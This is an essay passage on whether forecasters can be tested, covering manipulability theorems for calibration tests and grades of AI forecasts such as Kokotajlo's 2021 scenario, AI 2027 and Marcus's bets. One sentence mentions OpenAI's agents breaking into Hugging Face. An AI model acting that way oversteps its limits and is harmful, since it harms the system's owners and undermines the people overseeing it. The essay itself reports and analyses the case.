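John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to finite games in which both sides may randomise. If a player has a good enough reply to each strategy of the opponent, the theorem guarantees that he also has one randomised strategy that is good enough against all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knew how often her opponent chose each move could always find a reply that at least breaks even on average. She can also break even on average against any opponent, without knowing anything about him, by choosing each move with probability one third.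 The theorem likewise implies that one randomised way of forecasting gives good calibration against every possible sequence of weather.

Hart calculates that *N*³ days are enough to bring the expected gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 1/*N*. So 1,000 days are enough for a gap of ten percentage points, and a million days are enough for a gap of one point. That guarantee is of little use to a pundit who has made only a dozen forecasts. But with so few forecasts, an ignorant forecaster might also pass by luck, and an expert might fail.

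*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simpler trick for a weaker test, which only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster says 50% on the first day. After that he says 100% whenever his forecasts have been too low on average and 0% whenever they have been too high. The sum of his forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than half a day, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual frequency. If a fair coin decided the weather, his Brier score would be about 0.5, twice as bad as saying 50% every day.

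### Why a harder test doesn't help

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that a stricter test won't catch an uninformed forecaster if it must also accept everyone who announces the true probabilities. He can produce forecasts that pass any such test, whatever happens.

Olszewski and Sandroni generalised the result. An expert named Bob gives forecasts to a tester named Alice, who knows nothing about how nature produces the outcomes. If Bob is ignorant, he can pass her test under three conditions:

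- The test is unlikely to reject a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are.
- Alice judges Bob only by what has happened so far and the forecasts he has made so far.
- Bob knows how Alice will test him, or guesses correctly.

If Alice's test accepts a true expert at least 95% of the time, an ignorant Bob can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as he likes, however much data she collects. The reasoning is the same as in the rain game. If Bob knew nature's strategy, he could announce the true probabilities, which the test accepts at least 95% of the time. So he has a good reply to each of nature's strategies, and a more general minimax theorem gives him one randomised strategy that works against all of them. Shmaya (2008) extended the result to practically any test of one person's day-by-day forecasts, even one that uses an infinite record.

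Setting a pass mark for the Brier score doesn't separate informed forecasters from uninformed ones. If a fair coin decided the weather, a perfect expert would say 50% every day and score 0.25. Alice has promised to accept that expert, so she has to accept a score of 0.25, which anyone can get by saying 50% every day.

Alice can't deter uninformed forecasters with fines either. Suppose she pays Bob for his forecasts and fines him if they fail the test. Olszewski and Sandroni show that if an informed expert would always accept this contract, an uninformed one would too, even if he judged it by the worst that could happen.

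These theorems concern what an impostor could do, but few pundits design randomised strategies to pass a particular test. A long record of sorting events correctly is therefore still good evidence that a forecaster knows something, though the tester can't have a guarantee unless she gives up one of the three conditions.

The easiest condition to give up is Bob's knowledge of the test. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy reliably passes every test that accepts true experts at least half the time. Alice could therefore keep her test secret until the forecasts are in. But a forecaster who then fails might suspect that she chose the test to make him fail, so she would need to leave a sealed copy beforehand with someone they both trust.

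Alice could also accept a small risk of rejecting true experts. Colin Stewart, an economist at the University of Toronto, shows that testing generally works again if she starts with probabilities for how nature might behave and allows true experts to fail in cases she considers very unlikely. But the verdict then depends on those probabilities. If she thinks an intelligence explosion is almost impossible, she may fail a forecaster who correctly expects one.

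### Limiting the theories, or demanding all of one

A tester can rule out some theories in advance. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of rain is never between 40% and 60%. A true expert can then name the likelier outcome each day and be right at least 60% of the time in the long run. An ignorant forecaster can't be sure of doing better than 50%, so a tester can tell them apart. But Olszewski and Sandroni found that some restrictions, such as requiring every probability to lie between 20% and 80%, would not stop impostors. And if the chance of rain really is 50% on some days, the 40–60% rule will exclude an honest expert who says so.

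*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) proposes a less arbitrary limit. It considers only theories whose unknown quantities an expert can learn from data, as in most standard statistics. The expert must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and the tester then checks that prediction. A true expert passes, and an impostor can't manipulate the test. The test would suit someone forecasting how often AI systems will complete a certain kind of task, but it would exclude someone who thinks AI progress will soon stop following any pattern in past data, which is roughly what Vinge believed about the Singularity.

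Another solution is to require a complete theory at the start. Bob then has to give a probability for every event after every possible history, including histories that never happen. Alice can count a forecast such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after too" against him before she has seen either day. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test of this kind that is unlikely to reject a true expert and that an uninformed forecaster can't be sure of passing.

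Bob needs 1,023 probabilities to give a complete theory of ten yes-or-no questions answered one after another, and more than a billion for thirty. Rejection can also come very late. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, proved that if Alice allows every possible theory, an impostor can avoid being discredited for as many periods as she names, which could be longer than the impostor's career.

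### Testing forecasters against each other

A listener who rejects an expert must still decide whom to believe. As *On comparison of expert* (2017) points out, she will probably turn to another expert or her own intuition, and she may not have tested that alternative either. Comparing forecasters from the start may therefore make more sense.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) separates informed forecasters from uninformed ones with a test called cross-calibration. The tester picks out the periods in which, for example, one economist gave a 40% chance of rising unemployment and another gave 30%. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if the disagreement continues long enough, at least one of the economists must fail. A true expert is certain to pass in the long run. An impostor tested alongside a true expert will fail for all but a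 set of ways nature could behave that is small in a technical sense.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, use a test that amounts to Bayes' rule. The tester multiplies together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and prefers the forecaster with the larger product. Suppose the two economists disagree in the same way for 100 quarters and unemployment rises in 30 of them. The likelihood ratio in favour of the economist who said 30% is

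```
(0.3/0.4)³⁰ × (0.7/0.6)⁷⁰ ≈ 8.7
```

After 25 years, a listener who began by trusting them equally would be about 90% confident in that economist. If one forecaster had said 90% and the other 10%, a single question would have given a ratio of 9. A test can therefore distinguish forecasters who disagree sharply much faster than forecasters who disagree a little.

To see why a rival matters, suppose someone tosses a coin at dawn, and the chance of rain is 90% after heads and 10% after tails. A forecaster who can't see the coin says 50% every day. He is perfectly calibrated, and if Alice tests him alone, she can't tell that anyone could do better. A rival who sees the coin will say 90% or 10% and beat him easily. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that their test can identify the informed forecaster with any desired degree of certainty within a fixed time, unless the uninformed forecaster's predictions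 are nearly always close to the truth. The time cross-calibration needs may have no such limit.

If neither forecaster knows anything, one of them still wins the likelihood test. Two impostors will almost never both pass a stricter version of Feinberg and Stewart's test, but some true experts fail it too. The stricter version assumes that the forecasters draw their random numbers separately, because impostors who coordinate can act as one person and manipulate the test. People who write about AI may come close to coordinating just by reading the same essays.

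### An event that happens at most once

None of these tests applies directly to the arrival of superintelligence, which will happen once or not at all. One event can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. The outcome could still be evidence for one forecaster over another, as with the forecasters who said 90% and 10%, but it would come too late to help anyone prepare.

Testers therefore have to use related questions they can settle sooner, such as when AI will complete a certain task or how much companies will spend on computing. Sarma and colleagues write that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration, and they recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones. Some dated predictions about AI can be scored, but skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well understands how quickly existing methods improve,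 but may have no idea what would happen once AI did all the research.

Questions whose answers depend on each other can also mislead the tester. Suppose an expert correctly gives a 60% chance to each of twenty AI milestones, all of which will happen if one new training method works and none of which will happen if it doesn't. The tester will find a frequency of 100% or 0%, so the expert will look badly calibrated even though her probabilities were right. She will score 0.16 if the method works and 0.36 if it doesn't. The twenty results amount to only one independent observation. The tester would learn more from questions about events that have different causes and are settled at different times, so that the expert can revise her later forecasts after seeing the earlier results.

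All the forecasters should answer the same questions. Otherwise, some will choose easy ones and score well whether or not they are informed. For example, someone who predicts every month that no AI system will win a Nobel Prize that month will get an excellent Brier score.

### Writing a forecast that somebody can score

None of these tests can score the forecast "AI will soon be doing research as well as people." "Soon" sets no deadline. "As well as people" could mean as well as an average student or the best scientist alive, and the forecaster can choose which after seeing the results. The forecast also gives no probability. If it said "may soon be", as companies' forecasts often do, no outcome could prove it wrong.

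A forecast that others can score has a date, a threshold, a named judge and a stated probability. The forecaster could write instead:

> This forecast applies only if METR publishes, by 31 December 2028, a test in which one AI system works without human help to answer the questions behind 20 unpublished machine-learning papers. There is a 60% chance that expert reviewers who don't know who wrote what will prefer the system's work to the original paper in at least 10 cases.

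This borrows from the 2026 experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio described. The papers have to be unpublished because a system's training data might otherwise include the answers. Sarma and colleagues report that such contamination is widespread, and that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years. The last sentence is needed because METR might run out of money or interest, which would not be evidence about AI.

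People could disagree about who should judge. METR has done an assessment commissioned by Anthropic, and Sarma and colleagues want institutions that forecast AI to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. A university might satisfy more people. The judge also needs access to the evidence. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, but outsiders can't measure that share without the companies' help.

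Meeting these requirements makes a comparison possible but doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything. Ann's forecasts met all of them, and Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) found that demanding falsifiable theories is not enough alone to separate informed experts from uninformed ones.

The rewritten forecast is also much narrower than the original, and a forecaster who gets it wrong could reply that it was never really about superintelligence. To prevent this, he could say beforehand how the result would change his mind. Suppose he would give superintelligence by 2035 a 30% chance if the AI system succeeds and 10% if it fails. Provided that the test is certain to go ahead, his probability today must be

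```
0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%
```

If he tells audiences that superintelligence by 2035 is more likely than not, at least one of his numbers is wrong, and we can tell without waiting until 2028. He has in effect provided a small part of the complete theory that Alice demanded from Bob.

If a sceptic answers the same question with 5%, success would favour the enthusiast by a ratio of 0.60/0.05, or 12. Failure would favour the sceptic by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. The sceptic can lose more because he gave the more confident answer.

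## How earlier forecasts about AI scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which two groups of forecasters answered the same questions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes one group as experts on AI and other possible threats to humanity, and the other as superforecasters, people who had forecast near-term events unusually well. The tournament ran from June to October, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another.

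### Experts and superforecasters

By mid-2025 the institute could settle 38 of the 172 questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it lists the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
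| Best score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, which was enough for gold.

The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 in the experts' favour, but multiplying is valid only if the outcomes were independent. All four depended on language models getting much better at reasoning, so together they are little stronger as evidence than a single question with a ratio of about 4. Williams cites the superforecasters' 2.3% for the gold medal as a sign that the record on capabilities favours people who expect dramatic progress. That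 forecast does count against the superforecasters, but the experts gave only 8.6%, so they didn't foresee the medal either.

The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters said $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their accuracy on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about technology rather than knowledge of AI.

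Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

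The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. These rules wouldn't help decide whether AI will cause an intelligence explosion, because the disagreement there is about whether the trend will continue.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a forecast written as a history of each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote the history of 2022 first, assumed it was true, and wrote each later history to follow from the one before. He attached no probabilities to the events and fully expected the real world to diverge from them quickly.

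Clara Collier went through the essay with him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). Jonny Spicer had graded its first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), and Scott Alexander, who later worked with Kokotajlo on the scenario *AI 2027*, listed some misses in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). Their comments support roughly these grades:

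| Forecast, with the year given in the essay | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities and the industry** | | |
| Companies turn large models into chatbots (2022) | OpenAI released ChatGPT that November | Right |
| Revenue repays training costs within about a year (2023) | It did | Right |
| The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations (2024) | Outside estimates were close | Right |
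| Nobody trains a substantially bigger model (2024) | Companies trained some bigger ones but also turned to efficiency | Disputed |
| The US and China fight over chips (2024) | The US restricted exports in 2022 | Right, but too late |
| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
| Developers make models run longer before they answer (2025) | They did | Right |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts (2025) | Meta's Cicero came close in 2022 | Too late |
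| AI assistants do valuable work (2026) | They do | Right |
| Assistants learn by playing games and play them with users (2026) | Developers trained them mainly on mathematics, coding and web research | Wrong |
| **Social effects** | | |
| Excitement fades and the number of chatbot users levels off (2024) | Use kept growing | Wrong |
| AI propaganda badly distorts public opinion (2024–26) | It had much less visible effect | Mostly wrong |
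| The internet splits into separate ideological territories (2026) | Left and right still share the largest platforms | Wrong |

The technical forecasts did much better than the social ones. Kokotajlo foresaw that models trained to predict text would become chatbots, then systems that write out their reasoning, then agents, and he was nearly right about the years. He told Collier that at each stage he had asked what the obvious next step would be, and that he had been lucky with the exact dates.

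His political forecasts depended on the choices of companies and governments. In 2021 he thought technology companies were using moderation to favour the left. He expected AI to make them more effective at this, which would drive conservatives to build their own internet. Instead, companies grew less willing to moderate in that way, and Elon Musk bought Twitter.

Kokotajlo accepts that he was probably wrong about propaganda. But the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, so he thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted or close to nothing. That is a fair point, but it also means that nobody can give him credit for the forecast. He also predicted that the internet would split, which is easier to check and didn't happen.

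Spicer extracted 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 from Kokotajlo's forecast. By his yearly counts, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. The share he judged right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. He also had the impression that the technical predictions had done better than those about society, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated AI.

These grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. One of the 35 predictions was "The hype is building", which few people would have denied. Spicer praised the forecast that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024, whereas Collier told Kokotajlo that it had been partly wrong. Spicer also changed several grades after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, so his review is not entirely independent.

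### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional company whose AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In *50*, an interview by Filan (2026), Lifland said that the team had tried to choose the most likely version of the main points but had to invent details it considered unlikely. For example, the team put the chance of AI systems having the goals described in the story at perhaps 10 or 20%.

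The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its first year in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number it compared the change that had occurred with the change it had predicted:

```
pace = actual change / predicted change
```

The best model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, was forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so progress was about 19% of the forecast pace. Across all categories, progress averaged about 65% of the forecast pace.

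That figure depends on how the project weighted its predictions. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The project, which scored its own predictions, averaged the category scores so that computing power wouldn't dominate. Counting every prediction equally would have given a higher score, with an average of 75% and a median of 84%.

One of the grades also depends on an error in the original forecast. The project had predicted how quickly AI would become able to do longer coding tasks, measured by the time they take people. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in a graph published with the scenario, but the graph was wrong. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that the graph was meant to show.

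AI companies' revenue and valuations grew about as fast as the scenario forecast. OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. Its valuation reached $500 billion that October, four months later than a company reached that value in the scenario. By the end of 2026, the scenario's leading company has revenue of $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, already a rate of $67 billion a year, and investors valued the company at over $2 trillion when it went public in November.

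The lowest grade was for the speed-up of AI research, the most important quantity in the scenario because the intelligence explosion depends on it. *AI 2027* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would make progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast as it would be with people working alone. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace on this measure at only about 17%. The project told a reader that it had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers at the start of 2025, because METR had not yet published an experiment in which AI tools made programmers slower. The 17% therefore doesn't mean that the speed-up had grown at 17% of the predicted rate.

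A hiker could make the same mistake. Suppose he thinks he is starting at 500 metres and expects to reach 800 by noon, but he actually starts at 250 and reaches 550. He has climbed 300 metres, as he predicted. Measured from 500 metres, however, he has gained only 50, so his pace would be graded as 50/300, or 17%, of what he predicted.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gave a much higher figure, estimating that the company's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concluded that progress was several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He also noted that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies the dangers of advanced AI, had expected a speed-up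 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The scenario's figure of 1.9 compares software progress with what people could do unaided, while METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic's recent benchmark scores with its earlier ones. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which is 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over an earlier rate of 1. If all of the earlier progress came from software, AI made software progress about 1.7 times as fast. If only half did, and all of the extra progress came from software, AI raised the rate of software progress from 0.5 to 1.22, making it about 2.4 times as fast. Anthropic could therefore be slightly behind the scenario or well ahead of it.

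The project also used its grade to correct its dates. In the scenario, explosive progress runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project changed that to mid-2028 to mid-2030. It has since moved its dates earlier.

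This calculation assumes that the scenario is wrong only about speed. The events of 2025 can't test that assumption, because someone who expected no intelligence explosion could have made the same forecasts for that year, which were better coding agents and unreliable personal assistants. Those forecasts held up well. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) found that agents had made enormous progress in research and coding but had disappointed consumers.

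### Sceptics and enthusiasts with deadlines

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, trains large neural networks on data. Marcus argued that making these networks bigger would not give them real understanding and that researchers should combine them with older, rule-based methods. Williams mentions the essay's thesis as an example of poor scepticism.

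Marcus was wrong if he meant that AI based on deep learning would soon stop improving, as the tournament's AI questions show, but he was partly right if he meant that developers would gain less and less from just making models bigger. The AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Much of the recent improvement came from training models to reason for longer. Marcus gave neither a date nor a threshold, so his defenders and critics can each choose the meaning that suits them.

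His forecasts with deadlines did better. In March 2024 he predicted that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten GPT-4-level models, price wars, no massive advance, no reliable fix for AI systems making things up, and only modest corporate adoption. Most of that happened. The most doubtful prediction is "no massive advance", because OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September.

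Marcus has also bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI won't be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, both for charity. Marcus comes out ahead on average if his chance of winning is above about 9%, while Brundage needs a chance above about 91%, so accepting the bet is much stronger evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's. The tasks include turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check and writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025. These forecasts could easily have been wrong, which makes them more useful than the essay about the wall. But Marcus chose a demanding list, so winning the bet wouldn't show that AI had stalled.

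Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, have made few predictions that anyone can score yet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. A single year of ordinary growth is only weak evidence for this, although an intelligence explosion in 2027 would refute it. In the essay they also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested, but neither has a deadline. An AI system that clearly outperformed trained people at either task would prove them wrong, but if one system fails to, a later one might still succeed.

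A less well-known sceptic took a larger risk in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), predicting that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The first prediction looks doubtful after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the second after METR's assessment. Whether either has failed depends on what "scary" and "meaningfully" mean. People at Anthropic still direct the research, so the sceptic could say AI is helping them rather than improving itself.

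Other forecasters underestimated AI in ways that are easier to score. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) concedes that a forecast made with 80% confidence had failed by August. The forecast was that no general-purpose AI would play a video game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old during 2026. In June, Anthropic's Fable model finished one of the Pokémon games in about 50 hours. About one in five forecasts made with 80% confidence should fail, so a single failure does not show poor judgment.

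Enthusiasts also made predictions with deadlines that turned out wrong. Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* judges mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company's system would prove theorems as well as he could by the same date, and it didn't. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, but Williams reports that AI appears to have solved one in 2026. If so, McLau's date was off by less than a year. Someone who had confidently said "not for decades" would have been much further off, but would not have been proved wrong by the end of 2025.

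### Kurzweil's grades

Ray Kurzweil's record shows how much a score depends on who does the grading. In 2010, he graded 147 of the predictions about 2009 that he had made in a 1999 book. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, a success rate of 86%.

Stuart Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 claims and asked volunteers to assess them. The volunteers judged a little over 40% of the claims true or weakly true, and about as many false or weakly false. In a similar exercise on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, volunteers judged more than half false.

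Kurzweil counted predictions that came true a year or two late as "essentially correct", but this explains only a small part of the difference. Without those 12 predictions, his own score would still have been 78%. Most of the disagreement must come from how he and the volunteers divided up and interpreted his text. If a book predicts that people will commonly use a device, its author may count the prediction as correct once the device is on sale, while a stranger may want to see many people using it.

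Spicer graded Kokotajlo's forecasts on a scale from 0 for wrong to 2 for right and reported an average of 1.43, although his published yearly counts work out to 1.34. The research group Arb had earlier given the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov 0.82 on the same scale. Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, and Kokotajlo only one to three, so we can't tell from these scores which of them was the better forecaster.

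Some graders now get help from AI. Spicer tried OpenAI's o3-mini, whose grades differed from his by an average of 0.75 on the two-point scale. It also graded a prediction about 2030, even though that year had not arrived. *How did Leo do* (2026) relied on Anthropic's Claude to check *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. Newer models are much better than o3-mini, but graders still need to check a sample of their verdicts.

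### Luck and selection

If 1,000 people guess the answers to five questions, with an even chance of getting each one right, about 31 will get all five right, since 1,000/2⁵ = 31.25. A journalist who interviews only those 31 will meet people whose perfect records are due to luck.

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 know something and are right 90% of the time. About 6 of them will get all five questions right, and so will about 31 of the other 990, so only 16% of the people with perfect records are informed. If everyone with a perfect record then answers five new questions, between 3 and 4 of the informed people and about 1 of the lucky ones will get all of those right, which raises the informed share to 78%. The second success is much better evidence than the first because the listener chose whom to watch before seeing the result.

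Kokotajlo had few competitors, so his accuracy is less likely to be pure luck. In his 2021 essay, he challenged future critics to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. But people went back to his essay because it had turned out to be accurate, and they would have paid much less attention to an equally detailed scenario that was badly wrong.

Spicer's 19 correct predictions also weren't independent. Many of them followed from the idea that language models would keep improving and that developers would turn them into agents, so the 19 together are much weaker evidence than 19 independent successes would be.

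*AI 2027* is closer to the second round of questions, because its readers could decide to follow Kokotajlo before they knew how accurate the forecast would be. In its first year, most of its numerical predictions were too fast, but it was right about the general direction. That is a good result, though easier to achieve than his result in 2021, because he was looking only months ahead and many other people now expected better agents.

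Collier, who describes herself as a sensible moderate by instinct, told Kokotajlo she was nervous about a remark she had seen on Twitter that "crazy bullish futurists" had been right about AI more often than sensible moderates. Kokotajlo agreed with the remark, but conceded that Dario Amodei and some others had been too optimistic about when AGI would arrive. The claim is hard to test because nobody has a full list of either group, and people will find it convincing if they remember Kokotajlo's forecasts but forget Taelin's.

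### From benchmarks to consequences

Forecasters can overestimate AI's progress on a benchmark and still underestimate its consequences. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also expected AI companies' revenue to be about half of what it was.

Two people can also expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores imply for human-level AI. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores, for example on the mathematics test FrontierMath. But it noted that someone might expect human-level AI later only because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. Lifland and the company Mechanize, for instance, disagree about how good a guide benchmarks are, and a correct forecast of next year's scores wouldn't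 show which of them is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurately participants in the 2022 tournament had answered the questions that have since been settled with the probabilities they had given to catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. Readers therefore can't settle the argument by siding with the people who have the best short-term records, since those people disagree with one another. Skill at short-range forecasting may still help with long-range questions, because nobody knows yet who was right about 2100.

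Kokotajlo's record suggests that some consequences are easier to predict than others. He was right that models would soon earn back what they cost to train, but wrong about propaganda and the split internet. Revenue follows fairly closely from capability, because a system that does useful work can be sold, while political effects depend on many other people's decisions. Aschenbrenner's forecasts may show the same pattern. A reader of *How did Leo do* thought that Aschenbrenner's prediction of an AI race with China, which was central to his essay, had held up less well than the rest.

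Forecasts of the consequences that matter most to the superintelligence view haven't been tested. When Collier asked how much the 2021 essay's success should make her trust *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said the earlier scenario covered a longer period, but the later one predicts more technological changes, including new kinds of AI and an intelligence explosion.

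The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists; the superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. Others cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the US economy made up of software and information services. If AI has begun to replace labour on a large scale by then, those two measures should show it, even if Bostrom has not said that AGI exists.

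## Rival views that predict the same near future, and measurements that could separate them

Two people can disagree completely about what AI will do to the world and still make the same forecasts for next year. If they do, next year's events won't show which of them to believe, even if both forecast accurately. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known statements of the superintelligence view and the normal technology view, turned out in 2025 to imply nearly the same forecasts for the near future.

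### The two views

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish how quickly a laboratory can improve AI from how quickly anyone can put it to use. After researchers develop a method, other people have to turn it into products and firms have to reorganise their work around them. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor in the late nineteenth century gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories to give each machine its own motor.

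In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 Asterisk essay they wrote with their opponents, Narayanan and Kapoor say AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines have already done with most physical work. But they expect people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least the next fifty years. They also doubt that a company working only in the laboratory could build AI that does everything people do, because they think such a system would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. For example, a mattress falls off a lorry in front of a self-driving car so rarely that developers need a great many miles of driving to find out how the car responds.

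Kokotajlo, Lifland and their *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen think a laboratory could get much further alone. AI research happens mostly on computers, so AI systems that replaced the researchers could build better successors before the rest of the economy had adjusted to the last version. A supplement to *AI 2027* roughly estimates that AI progress would be 5 times as fast as unaided people could make it once AI can do all the coding, 25 times as fast once AI matches the best human researchers at everything they do, and 250 times as fast once it far surpasses them.

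### A two-day search for disagreements

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. They spent two days looking for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted the joint essay, and the others revised it with him until all six accepted it.

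"Strong AGI" here means AI systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI is near. If AI automates one part of a research project, another part will hold it up, so research as a whole will speed up, "but not dramatically so".

They also agree that the results would not be normal if somebody developed strong AGI and put it to use within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. The two sides therefore disagree less about what strong AGI would do than about whether anyone can build it that soon.

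Both sides expected the following by 2029:

- AI systems might match or beat human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, possibly by 2027 or 2028.
- AI systems might still fail at errands such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI would probably not exist yet. People would still do most jobs, and AI systems would not be able to "independently discover new science".

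The *AI 2027* group "only barely" agreed with the last of these. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. These dates were two to four years later than the ones they gave when they published the scenario.

### The shared predictions after one year

The prediction about benchmarks looks sound. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reported in November 2026 that the benchmarks Anthropic uses were increasingly saturated, with models already scoring close to the maximum. The prediction about errands has also held up, since agents still disappointed consumers despite enormous progress in coding.

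The prediction about new science may already have failed. In a 2026 essay for the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam cites OpenAI's report of an AI-generated proof that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions.

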